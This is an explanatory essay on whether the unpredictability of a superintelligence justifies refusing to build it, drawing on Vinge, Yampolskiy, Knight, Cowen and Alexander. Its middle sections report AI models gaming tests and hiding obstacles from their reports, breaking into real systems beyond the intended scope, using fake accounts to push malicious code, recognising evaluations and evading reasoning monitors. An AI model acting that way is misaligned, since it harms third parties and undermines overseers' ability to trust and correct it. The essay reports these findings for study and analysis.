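# Does Not Knowing What a Smarter System Will Do Justify Refusing to Build It?

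## What is the dispute about?

A superintelligence is an AI system that would do nearly every intellectual task much better than any human. Several companies are trying to build one. Some people object that, whatever its design, the builders cannot predict what such a system will do or what the consequences will be, and that this ignorance is reason enough not to build it. Others reply that nobody who started a large project has ever known what its consequences would be, and that the objectors are really expressing how much risk they are willing to accept.

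In this dispute, "unpredictability" can mean that a builder cannot predict what the system will do next, or that the builder cannot predict what the world will look like afterwards. Writers on both sides often shift from one meaning to the other.

### The two arguments

The simplest argument against building a system smarter than its builders starts from the claim that it will make plans they cannot follow. It will act on the world, perhaps improve its own design, and so cause changes that nobody understands well enough to predict. The result might be wonderful, or it might be the end of humanity. The argument concludes that nobody should build the system without knowing which outcome to expect, and since nobody can know, nobody should build it.

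The best-known statement of the premise about forecasting is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said it would surprise him if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that natural selection tests adaptations slowly, on living animals, while humans can run the trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Smarter entities would speed up problem-solving again, and they could design still smarter entities in even less time. The mathematician I. J. Good had already described this loop in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion".

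Vinge's concern was what the loop does to foresight. It leads to a point where "our models must be discarded", which he called the Singularity. He thought science-fiction writers had run into it first, because the ones who extrapolated technology most carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". The event that sets off the runaway might surprise even the researchers responsible for it. About what comes a month or two later he had only analogies to offer, chiefly the rise of humankind. (A narrower idea now carries his name: Vingean uncertainty is being unable to predict a smarter agent's individual actions while still being able to predict that it will get what it aims at.)

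Vinge thought refusing to build was hopeless, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He thought people had some freedom to set the starting conditions, but admitted that the right nudge may be unclear, as it is when starting an avalanche.

Others took the step from "cannot forecast" to "should not build." In the magazine *Nautilus*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that controlling a superintelligent system would require the ability to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. Builders would lack these abilities even if they knew the system's ultimate goals, because working out how it would pursue them would take an intelligence equal to its own. They could have at most probabilistic confidence, which Hunt and Yampolskiy consider unacceptable with stakes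 this high. The two want development to pause now and companies to bear the burden of proving their products safe. Campaigners make a related complaint about existing systems. Programmers write the learning algorithm, but training produces the model itself, an enormous set of numbers that nobody can simply read. PauseAI's *AI models are unpredictable digital brains* adds that nobody can predict what these models will be able to do as they get bigger.

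Hunt and Yampolskiy's standard is very strict. They acknowledge that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematicians' proofs and engineers' software. A rule that demanded more confidence than this would forbid much besides superintelligence, so the argument has to rest mostly on the size of the stakes.

People on the other side mostly accept that nobody knows what a smarter system will do, but deny that this settles whether to build it. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, points out that nobody had any real idea at the start what changes printing or fossil fuels would bring. Printing helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen would still choose it "in a heartbeat". He recommends "radical agnosticism" about every specific AI scenario and going ahead with AI, partly because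 he thinks the calm of recent decades will end anyway, so things can't stay as they are.

Cowen's argument, taken a little further than he takes it, becomes a claim about preference. If the consequences of every large undertaking are unpredictable, then unpredictability cannot be a reason to refuse some and not others. On this view, people who would build and people who would refuse must differ in how much risk they will accept, and neither group is mistaken, any more than someone who dislikes mountaineering is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) that he would accept a chance of existential catastrophe of perhaps as high as 2% in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions.

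So the two camps start from much the same ignorance and give opposite advice. Seeing where they part takes some vocabulary.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings of "risk". Four are an unwanted event, the cause of the event, the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. The fifth, used in decision theory, concerns what the chooser knows. A person decides "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available, and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly available.

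The economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of that contrast in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer of ten thousand houses does not know which will burn, but knows from past fires roughly how many will, and can remove most of the uncertainty by pooling the houses. This works only if there is a group of similar cases to count. Knight thought that unmeasurable uncertainty arises mainly where no such group exists because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Building the first superintelligence would fit that description very well.

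Risk, in the strict sense, is a possible bad outcome to which people can assign a usable probability. Under deep uncertainty, which economists also call Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity, nobody can defend any single probability. The boundary between the two is blurry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probabilities are beyond doubt only in textbook cases such as fair dice and coins, so treating any other decision as one "under risk" is a simplification. That simplification is reasonable for an engineer with long records of a component's failures. It is harder to justify for experts estimating the failure rate of a new type of component, and sometimes the most anyone can offer is a range, such as "between 10% and 40%".

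Knight also wrote that his distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how someone acts when facing a single isolated decision. The person turns an opinion into something like "so many chances in a hundred" and treats it like any other odds. Knight doubted that intelligent people often see a decision as completely isolated, except when it stakes a whole fortune or a life. Building superintelligence looks like that kind of decision, made for everyone at once. So his book does not supply a special rule for choosing under deep uncertainty, and anyone who wants one has to argue for it separately.

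### A worked example

When the probabilities are usable, the standard way to compare options is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose that success, meaning a superintelligence that turns out as its builders hoped, is worth 100. The present course, without superintelligence, is worth 90. Disaster is worth 0 and cannot be undone. The numbers represent how good the person deciding considers each outcome. The 90 is an average that already includes the ordinary dangers of a world without superintelligence.

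Write p for the chance that building ends in disaster. Then the expected value of building is

(1 − p) × 100 + p × 0 = 100 − 100p

and the value of not building is 90. At a 5% chance of disaster, building is worth 95 and comes out ahead. At 20% it is worth 80 and falls behind. The two are equal when 100 − 100p = 90, which gives

p = 1 − 90/100 = 10%.

The break-even probability is the chance of disaster at which building and not building are equally good for a given decision maker. It is 10% in this example, because a builder risks losing 90 to gain 10 and so needs odds of success better than nine to one. As long as disaster counts as 0, only the ratio between the values of success and not building matters, so values of 1,000 and 900 would also give 10%.

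### Four ways to disagree

Two people can both follow this arithmetic without a slip and still give opposite advice.

They may disagree about the probability. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if someone develops AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that figure alongside the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe. If both hold the values above, somebody who shares Bengio's estimate will refuse to build, and somebody who puts the chance at 5% will go ahead.

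They may also disagree about what the outcomes are worth. Someone who rates the present course at 99 breaks even at a 1% chance of disaster, but lowering that rating to 50 raises the break-even chance to 50%. Vinge thought that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and someone who agrees might rate the worst case at −100, which lowers the break-even probability from 10% to 5%.

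Published thresholds for how much risk would justify refusing to build superintelligence differ widely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only people now alive and at first considers only their years of life. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it succeeds, supposing that it would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it and not building it then give the same expected years of life if the chance that it kills everyone is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

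*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead models how much risk a benevolent social planner would tolerate. One of its scenarios combines a tiny chance of immediate extinction with a possible catastrophe fifty years later, caused by a system that people can no longer correct. The planner accepts the technology only if the probability of ending up with such a system is below 1.2%. This model differs from Bostrom's in several ways, and the two thresholds do not describe quite the same event. Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing two life expectancies and does not reflect a preference for risk.

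Risk tolerance is a separate matter. It is how large a chance of disaster someone accepts for a given gain, when everyone agrees on the probabilities. The US standards institute NIST describes it as readiness to bear risk to achieve one's objectives, and its framework for managing AI risk does not prescribe how much anyone should have. Knight observed that some people want to be sure and will hardly "take chances" at all, while others seem to prefer uncertainty.

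Suppose two people in the example agree on the values and on an 8% chance of disaster. Building is then worth 92 on average, against 90 for the present course. Someone who goes by averages alone will build. Someone who is risk averse, and so prefers the safer of two options with the same average, may want more than two extra points before giving up a sure 90. If that person insists on an average of at least 95, the highest chance of disaster they will accept drops from 10% to 5%.

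The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of cautiousness from pessimism, which is a matter of belief. A pessimist gives bad outcomes a higher probability than the most plausible assignment does. A pessimist and a cautious person may both refuse to build the system, so an onlooker could not tell them apart by the refusal alone.

Finally, two people may disagree about whether waiting would teach them anything. This question arises because a disaster is permanent, whereas someone who holds off this year can usually still build later. Bostrom compares the situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The decision depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, the quality of life after a cure, and the chance that a more skilful surgeon will turn up. Waiting is also dangerous, because the disease continues to threaten the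 patient's life. Two patients who are equally afraid of the operation could still choose differently if only one of them expects better surgeons soon.

We therefore need to distinguish refusal, which is deciding not to build at all, from delay, which is deciding not to build until a stated condition is met. In the example, refusal has a value of 90. The value of delay can differ, because delay keeps the 100 possible but leaves people without the benefits for longer.

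Campaigners' labels do not always match the distinction between delay and refusal. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* would lift the ban once there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which makes it a delay. Hunt and Yampolskiy ask for a pause, but they also hold that the problem of controlling a self-improving AI has no solution. If they are right, a pause that lasts until someone solves it will never end, and so amounts to refusal. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.

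Anyone who calls the whole dispute a matter of preference attributes all of it to attitudes to risk. The later sections test that claim by examining the four differences separately, beginning with what a builder can and cannot predict about a smarter system.

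## What can and cannot be predicted about a system smarter than its builder?

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, which nobody on the team that built it could have done. The team couldn't predict its next move in a difficult position, but they had good grounds to expect it to beat almost anyone. So a builder can know a good deal about the outcome without knowing what the system will do to reach it. How far this applies to superintelligence depends on what made the outcome predictable in chess.

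### Predicting the result without the moves

An amateur cannot predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue will move in every position. An amateur who could would be able to play as well against Kasparov as Deep Blue did, by making the predicted moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The programmer of a superhuman chess program therefore cannot predict its moves without a machine's help, and the same limit applies to an AI agent that approves the design of its own successor.

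A reader objected in a comment under the article that someone with pen and paper could work through all of Deep Blue's computations and arrive at its exact move. That is true, but it would take absurdly long, and the person would be running the program rather than forecasting what it will do. A builder can more practically run a copy on a sealed computer and watch what it does. Such testing helps only as far as the test situations resemble the ones the system will meet later.

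How sure can the amateur be of losing? Chess players have Elo ratings, which are numbers calculated from their past results. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw ½, a loss 0) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

When the ratings are equal, d is 0 and the expected score is 1/2. A gap of 400 points gives 10^(−1) = 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A gap of 800 points gives 10^(−2) = 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 means 91 points in a hundred games, which could come from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws.

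This formula doesn't include any chess moves. Vingean uncertainty means that as the gap between the players grows, the weaker player becomes more certain of the result but less able to guess the moves that will lead to it.

Someone can know much more about how a game will end than about the moves leading to it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. An imaginary program called RandomBlue chooses its moves at random according to those probabilities. The human has the same expectations about either program's next move, but would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move that the human gave a 1% chance, it has probably found something good that the human missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

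The probabilities a human assigns to Deep Blue's moves reflect what the human cannot calculate. They leave out that Deep Blue selects its moves because they lead towards a win. So it would be a mistake to treat a smarter agent as random merely because nobody can say what it will do next.

But the forecast that Deep Blue will win relies on a lot of other knowledge. The rules of chess limit what it can do, everyone knows it is trying to win, and there are results of past games between strong players. A builder of superintelligence would be much worse off on all three counts.

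### Outside the chessboard

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when a person cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. At tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because that human can also play perfectly. At chess, a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but does know that the program won't tip the board over. Chess has fixed rules, but the only comparable rules in the world at large are the laws of physics.

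That guarantee fails if the tic-tac-toe player can act outside the game. In Yudkowsky's deliberately silly example, the player turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The rules of the game can't prevent this, because every game runs on a physical machine in the real world.

A builder can also be wrong about what its system can affect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models were doing hacking exercises and the instructions said that everything was a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the exercises to the open internet, and the models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations without needing to outwit anyone.

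In a stronger form of uncontainability, people would fail to recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could understand running river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because understanding why it works requires facts about the world that nobody knew then. If a superintelligence knew facts of that sort, its builders could read its plan in full and still not know what the plan would do.

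*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes arguments on both sides about how often a smarter system would do things we could not foresee. Human psychology is rich and poorly understood, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it, so a smarter agent could probably find more. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, even though people in both had the same kind of brain. But some domains are well understood. Chemists know enough about chemistry to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

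But surprise alone doesn't show superior intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that a system less competent than humans overall can still surprise them by searching among possibilities they find hard to think about. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour can be read this way. This matters for the evidence from existing models below, because a model may surprise its developers just because they understand it badly.

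### What Yampolskiy proved

Hunt and Yampolskiy claim that builders could not work out how a superintelligence would pursue its goals, even if they knew the goals. This claim comes from a proof by contradiction in Yampolskiy's 2019 paper. The proof starts from the assumption that builders could work this out and derives something impossible.

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
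2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Whoever makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
5. So some person is as smart as a system that is smarter than every person. This is impossible, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The argument generalizes the chess argument, and it has some gaps, including one at step 4. If a superintelligence published an honest timetable of what it will do next week, anyone who read it could predict those actions exactly, and could copy some of them, without becoming any smarter. To rule this out, the proof has to count only predictions that a person reaches by their own reasoning, and it has to assume that the person has no more time to think than the system does. Builders who want to rely on the timetable would also need some reason to believe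 it.

The contradiction comes from assuming that a person could match the superintelligence on its decisions in general. Refuting this assumption shows that the person must fail on some decisions, but not that they fail on nearly all of them. Some decisions are easy to predict. For example, a beginner can predict what the best chess program will do when it has only one legal move.

Yampolskiy limits the result to predicting "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take. It does not rule out statistical prediction that does better than chance. The developers of Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, did not know every move their programs would make. They did predict that the programs would try to win, and they won. Yampolskiy compares this to predicting an ordinary physical process without knowing what each atom does.

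So the proof is about unpredictability in the first sense, the builder's inability to say what the system will do. It doesn't directly establish anything about the outcome.

The paper also appeals to two limits on computation. Rice's theorem states that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that some processes have to be run to find out what they will do. But both limits apply to ordinary software too. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent engineers from proving things about a particular program that they designed to make such proofs possible. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one follows the large-scale pattern and ignores the details.

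A passing remark by Yampolskiy may better support the case for refusal. He writes that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. This doesn't matter in chess, where a program that gives up most of its pieces on the way to checkmate still wins, and nothing off the board changes. Outside chess, people care what a system uses up on the way to its goal, and they can correctly predict that it will reach the goal without knowing what it will use up. But the number of bad paths doesn't determine how likely the system is to take one. Most of the possible routes from a kitchen to a bedroom go through a window, yet people use the door. The likelihood depends on what the system is trying to achieve and avoid.

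Yampolskiy also cites people who think much about the distant outcome is foreseeable. Bostrom, commenting on Vinge, expected with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that the future might be predictable in much more detail, because an advanced system could make the world conform to its values. If its makers decide what those values are, one could forecast the future by finding out what the makers want. The scientist Michael Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody can make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, since one can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid.

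These forecasts vary a lot in how much they help someone decide whether to build. Knowing that a superintelligence would expand into space, or that it could not exceed the speed of light, does not help predict whether people would survive. Bostrom's forecast from values would help, but it assumes that the system ends up with its makers' values.

In 2019, Yampolskiy drew a milder conclusion than he and Hunt did four years later. He held that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe, but that people can still work towards safer AI because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

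### Systems whose aims nobody wrote

Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had written the criterion by which it chose its moves. Nobody writes such a criterion into a trained AI model. Developers can describe how they want the model to behave and train it towards that description, but they mostly have to watch what the model does to find out what the training produced.

Builders can learn quite a lot about a smarter system by watching what it does. Arbital points out that if the results of an agent's past actions can be described compactly, one can guess that those results are its goal and expect more of them, without being able to predict a single action. People predict each other in roughly this way.

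Several goals can fit the same record of behavior. A coding model that has passed every automated test so far might be trying to write correct code, to pass tests, or to produce whatever its graders will accept. As long as the tests are good, all three goals lead to the same code. The differences show up only when a test is wrong, and by then the model may be doing work that matters.

Some predictions are possible even without knowing a system's goal. A person who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electrical power efficiently, whatever the power was for. By the same reasoning, Arbital suggests that people may be surer of an agent's intermediate strategies than of its final goals. Very different goals call for many of the same means, such as energy, which researchers call instrumental convergence. But predicting that a superintelligence will gather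 energy, without knowing what it wants the energy for, if anything supports refusing to build it.

Under Vingean uncertainty, a builder can therefore be confident about the result if the system is very capable and the builder knows what it aims at. A builder who is wrong about the aim may be just as confident and get a different result, which a more capable system will bring about more reliably.

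### Forecasting what models can do

Developers of current AI systems have been better at predicting what their models can do than how the models will behave, though none of these systems is a superintelligence.

Capabilities have tended to follow trends, so extrapolating from earlier models can give a rough prediction of what a new one will be able to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each new model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, but the results were still consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance over earlier models.

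The same evaluation shows that this method is reaching its limits, because METR did not have enough hard tasks to put an upper bound on what Mythos 5 can do. When a model gets nearly everything right, its score no longer measures how good it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the top tier of a difficult mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on a reasoning benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own models, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research now have the same problem.

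Progress along the trend is also uneven. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview was unusually large, while an internal Anthropic model called Model 2 was only a small step. A forecaster who had the trend right could easily have been wrong about either model.

People can disagree about what a model can do even after it exists. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for when models begin to automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with extensive access to private data, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

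Automated research is also what is most likely to break the trend. If models speed up the work of making better models, progress could depart from the trend entirely, much as Vinge described. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks this is so uncertain that it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even over a period of months.

### Forecasting how models behave

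A benchmark score doesn't reveal what a model will do with its abilities, and here developers have had some bad surprises.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports one of the best-known surprises in training a language model. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics, people or AI. Afterwards, the model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice, in reply to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, and less often on a wider set. The original GPT-4o never did so on the selected questions. The effect went away when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security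 class, which suggests that the model had generalized from something like the intent behind the code.

Betley and colleagues also checked whether other researchers had expected this finding. Before publishing, they gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is better evidence than asking people after they have heard a result, because they then tend to say they expected it.

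More recently, Vaid (2026) studied groups of models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, running 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents built on six frontier models. Each agent was in the same situation as the coding model above, except that Vaid had deliberately broken one of the programming problem's automated tests so that correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code specially to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

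Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's submitted code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Small changes in wording also mattered. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams with an empty file and without that sentence.

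Cheating spread through larger groups too. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted", 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first problem, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have forecast a cheating rate of about 7% and been far off about the teams. But Vaid preregistered the experiments and based them on the theory that people are more willing to break a rule when they have seen others break it with approval. The theory correctly predicted that an "accepted" label would make agents copy a cheat, and the effect was strong. It was less accurate about how much agents would cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when the label said "rejected", and when an AI reviewer turned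 down all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway.

Other results were reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents prevented most cheating as long as the system had not accepted the cheat. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

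Models have also surprised developers outside planned experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking skills by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

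Nobody had forecast the fake accounts. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces this incident and the earlier break-ins partly to two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both flaws in the documents it publishes with its models. It knew about the tendency but did not foresee what it would lead to, much as someone might know that a colleague is reckless without foreseeing what the colleague will do.

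The behaviour of these models has arguably been more predictable than people feared. After finding the four break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity, most of it from training and testing. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Developers also seem able to correct a fault once they have seen it. Prompted by an earlier incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

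This evidence deserves weight. If models were unpredictable in the way a chaotic process is, severe incidents would not be so rare among hundreds of millions of transcripts, and retraining would not change behaviour in the direction developers intended. But the evidence has limits. Anthropic's search started from signs of internet access, so it would have missed other kinds of misconduct, and an earlier, smaller search had overlooked one of the four incidents. A score of zero on a test that developers wrote after an incident shows only that they have dealt with something like that incident. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

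### Tests that a model can recognise

All of these forecasts assume that a model behaves in tests roughly as it will behave elsewhere. Nothing would have led Deep Blue to play differently in a practice game, but a model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave differently during the test.

OpenAI's models seem to be getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for OpenAI's November 2026 models, records more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model is also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol score about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but when they report on their work, both are more likely to leave out obstacles they knew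 about. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The similar scores OpenAI reports from one model to the next are what a developer would hope for, and suggest that behaviour changes gradually. Mowshowitz takes them as a sign that behaviour is getting worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores can't show which reading is right. Signs that a model recognises a test also don't prove that it behaves better as a result. Showing that would require comparing its conduct in tests it recognises with its conduct in situations it takes to be real.

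The same doubt applies to Claude's better results. Newer Anthropic models behaved better than Mythos 5 when the company and the UK institute investigated the fake-account incident. XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether the models had better training or recognised that they were being evaluated. These explanations lead to very different forecasts of what the models will do in ordinary use.

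For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tried to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating internal use of Codex, its coding agent. A test that closely resembles real work should be harder for the model to distinguish from it.

Anthropic has gone furthest in turning such evidence into an overall forecast. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and direct assessment of their behaviour. It also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Between one report and the next, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes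 settings from "very low" to "low".

METR, an outside reviewer, had accepted an earlier version of this argument. In March 2026 it judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, in part because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). By October it was more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim is correct, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They found the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would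 have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it asked for no redactions. The review's reasoning matters more here than its verdict. To forecast that a model won't cause a catastrophe because it isn't able to, an evaluator needs to know only what the model can do, which is what forecasters have predicted best so far. Builders could not make that forecast about a system much more capable than themselves, so they would have to rely on knowing what it aims at.

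## Does ignorance of the outcome favour building, refusing or neither?

If builders cannot tell what a superintelligence would aim for, they cannot forecast whether people would survive it. They still have to act on some estimate of the chance of disaster. In the earlier worked example, someone who goes by averages should build if that chance is below 10% and refuse if it is above. Because nobody can foresee the outcome, some people argue that the chance must be small, while others argue that it must be large.

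### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen made his argument in full on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He writes that most Americans alive today have known relative physical safety and no truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to end at least the second of these conditions. He concludes from the examples of printing and fossil fuels that people can forecast the short-term effects of such technologies, though imperfectly, but that nobody is good at forecasting the medium or long term, including Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

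People who worry about extinction have detailed arguments, but Cowen distrusts those arguments because of how arguing at length affects the person doing it. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everything ends is short and easy to tell, while a story in which a transformed world holds together needs many parts that nobody can yet describe. Someone who keeps comparing the two will grow more and more pessimistic and mistake the pessimism for foresight, which Cowen calls an "illusion of predictability". He thinks every specific future is a distant possibility, so the fact that extinction by AI is about as likely as the others shouldn't impress anyone.

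He then imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the calm is ending whatever happens with AI. He thinks people may as well get something in return for the upheaval, including help against other threats to human survival. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

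Cowen's reply about the plane doesn't depend on any claim about forecasting. In the worked example, it means that 90 is too high a value for the present course. Lowering that value to 70 raises the break-even probability of disaster from 10% to 30%. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 40% could agree with Cowen about this and still refuse to build. So Cowen's argument also requires extinction to be unlikely, and his main reason for thinking it is unlikely is that nobody can foresee such things.

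His point about pessimism is a fair reason to mark down an estimate reached by long argument, but it doesn't establish how far to mark it down. Forecasts of good outcomes, including the benefits Cowen expects from AI, are also uncertain because nobody can see far ahead. Justin Weinberg, in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, notes that calling AI as unpredictable as fire or printing is itself a bold prediction.

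Cowen still makes forecasts. In May 2026 he told a conference that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" (Fortune, 2026), and in August he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. He could defend these as short-term forecasts, a kind he had allowed, but some of the disasters people fear would come just as soon.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, but it would be strange to conclude that there was no need to worry.

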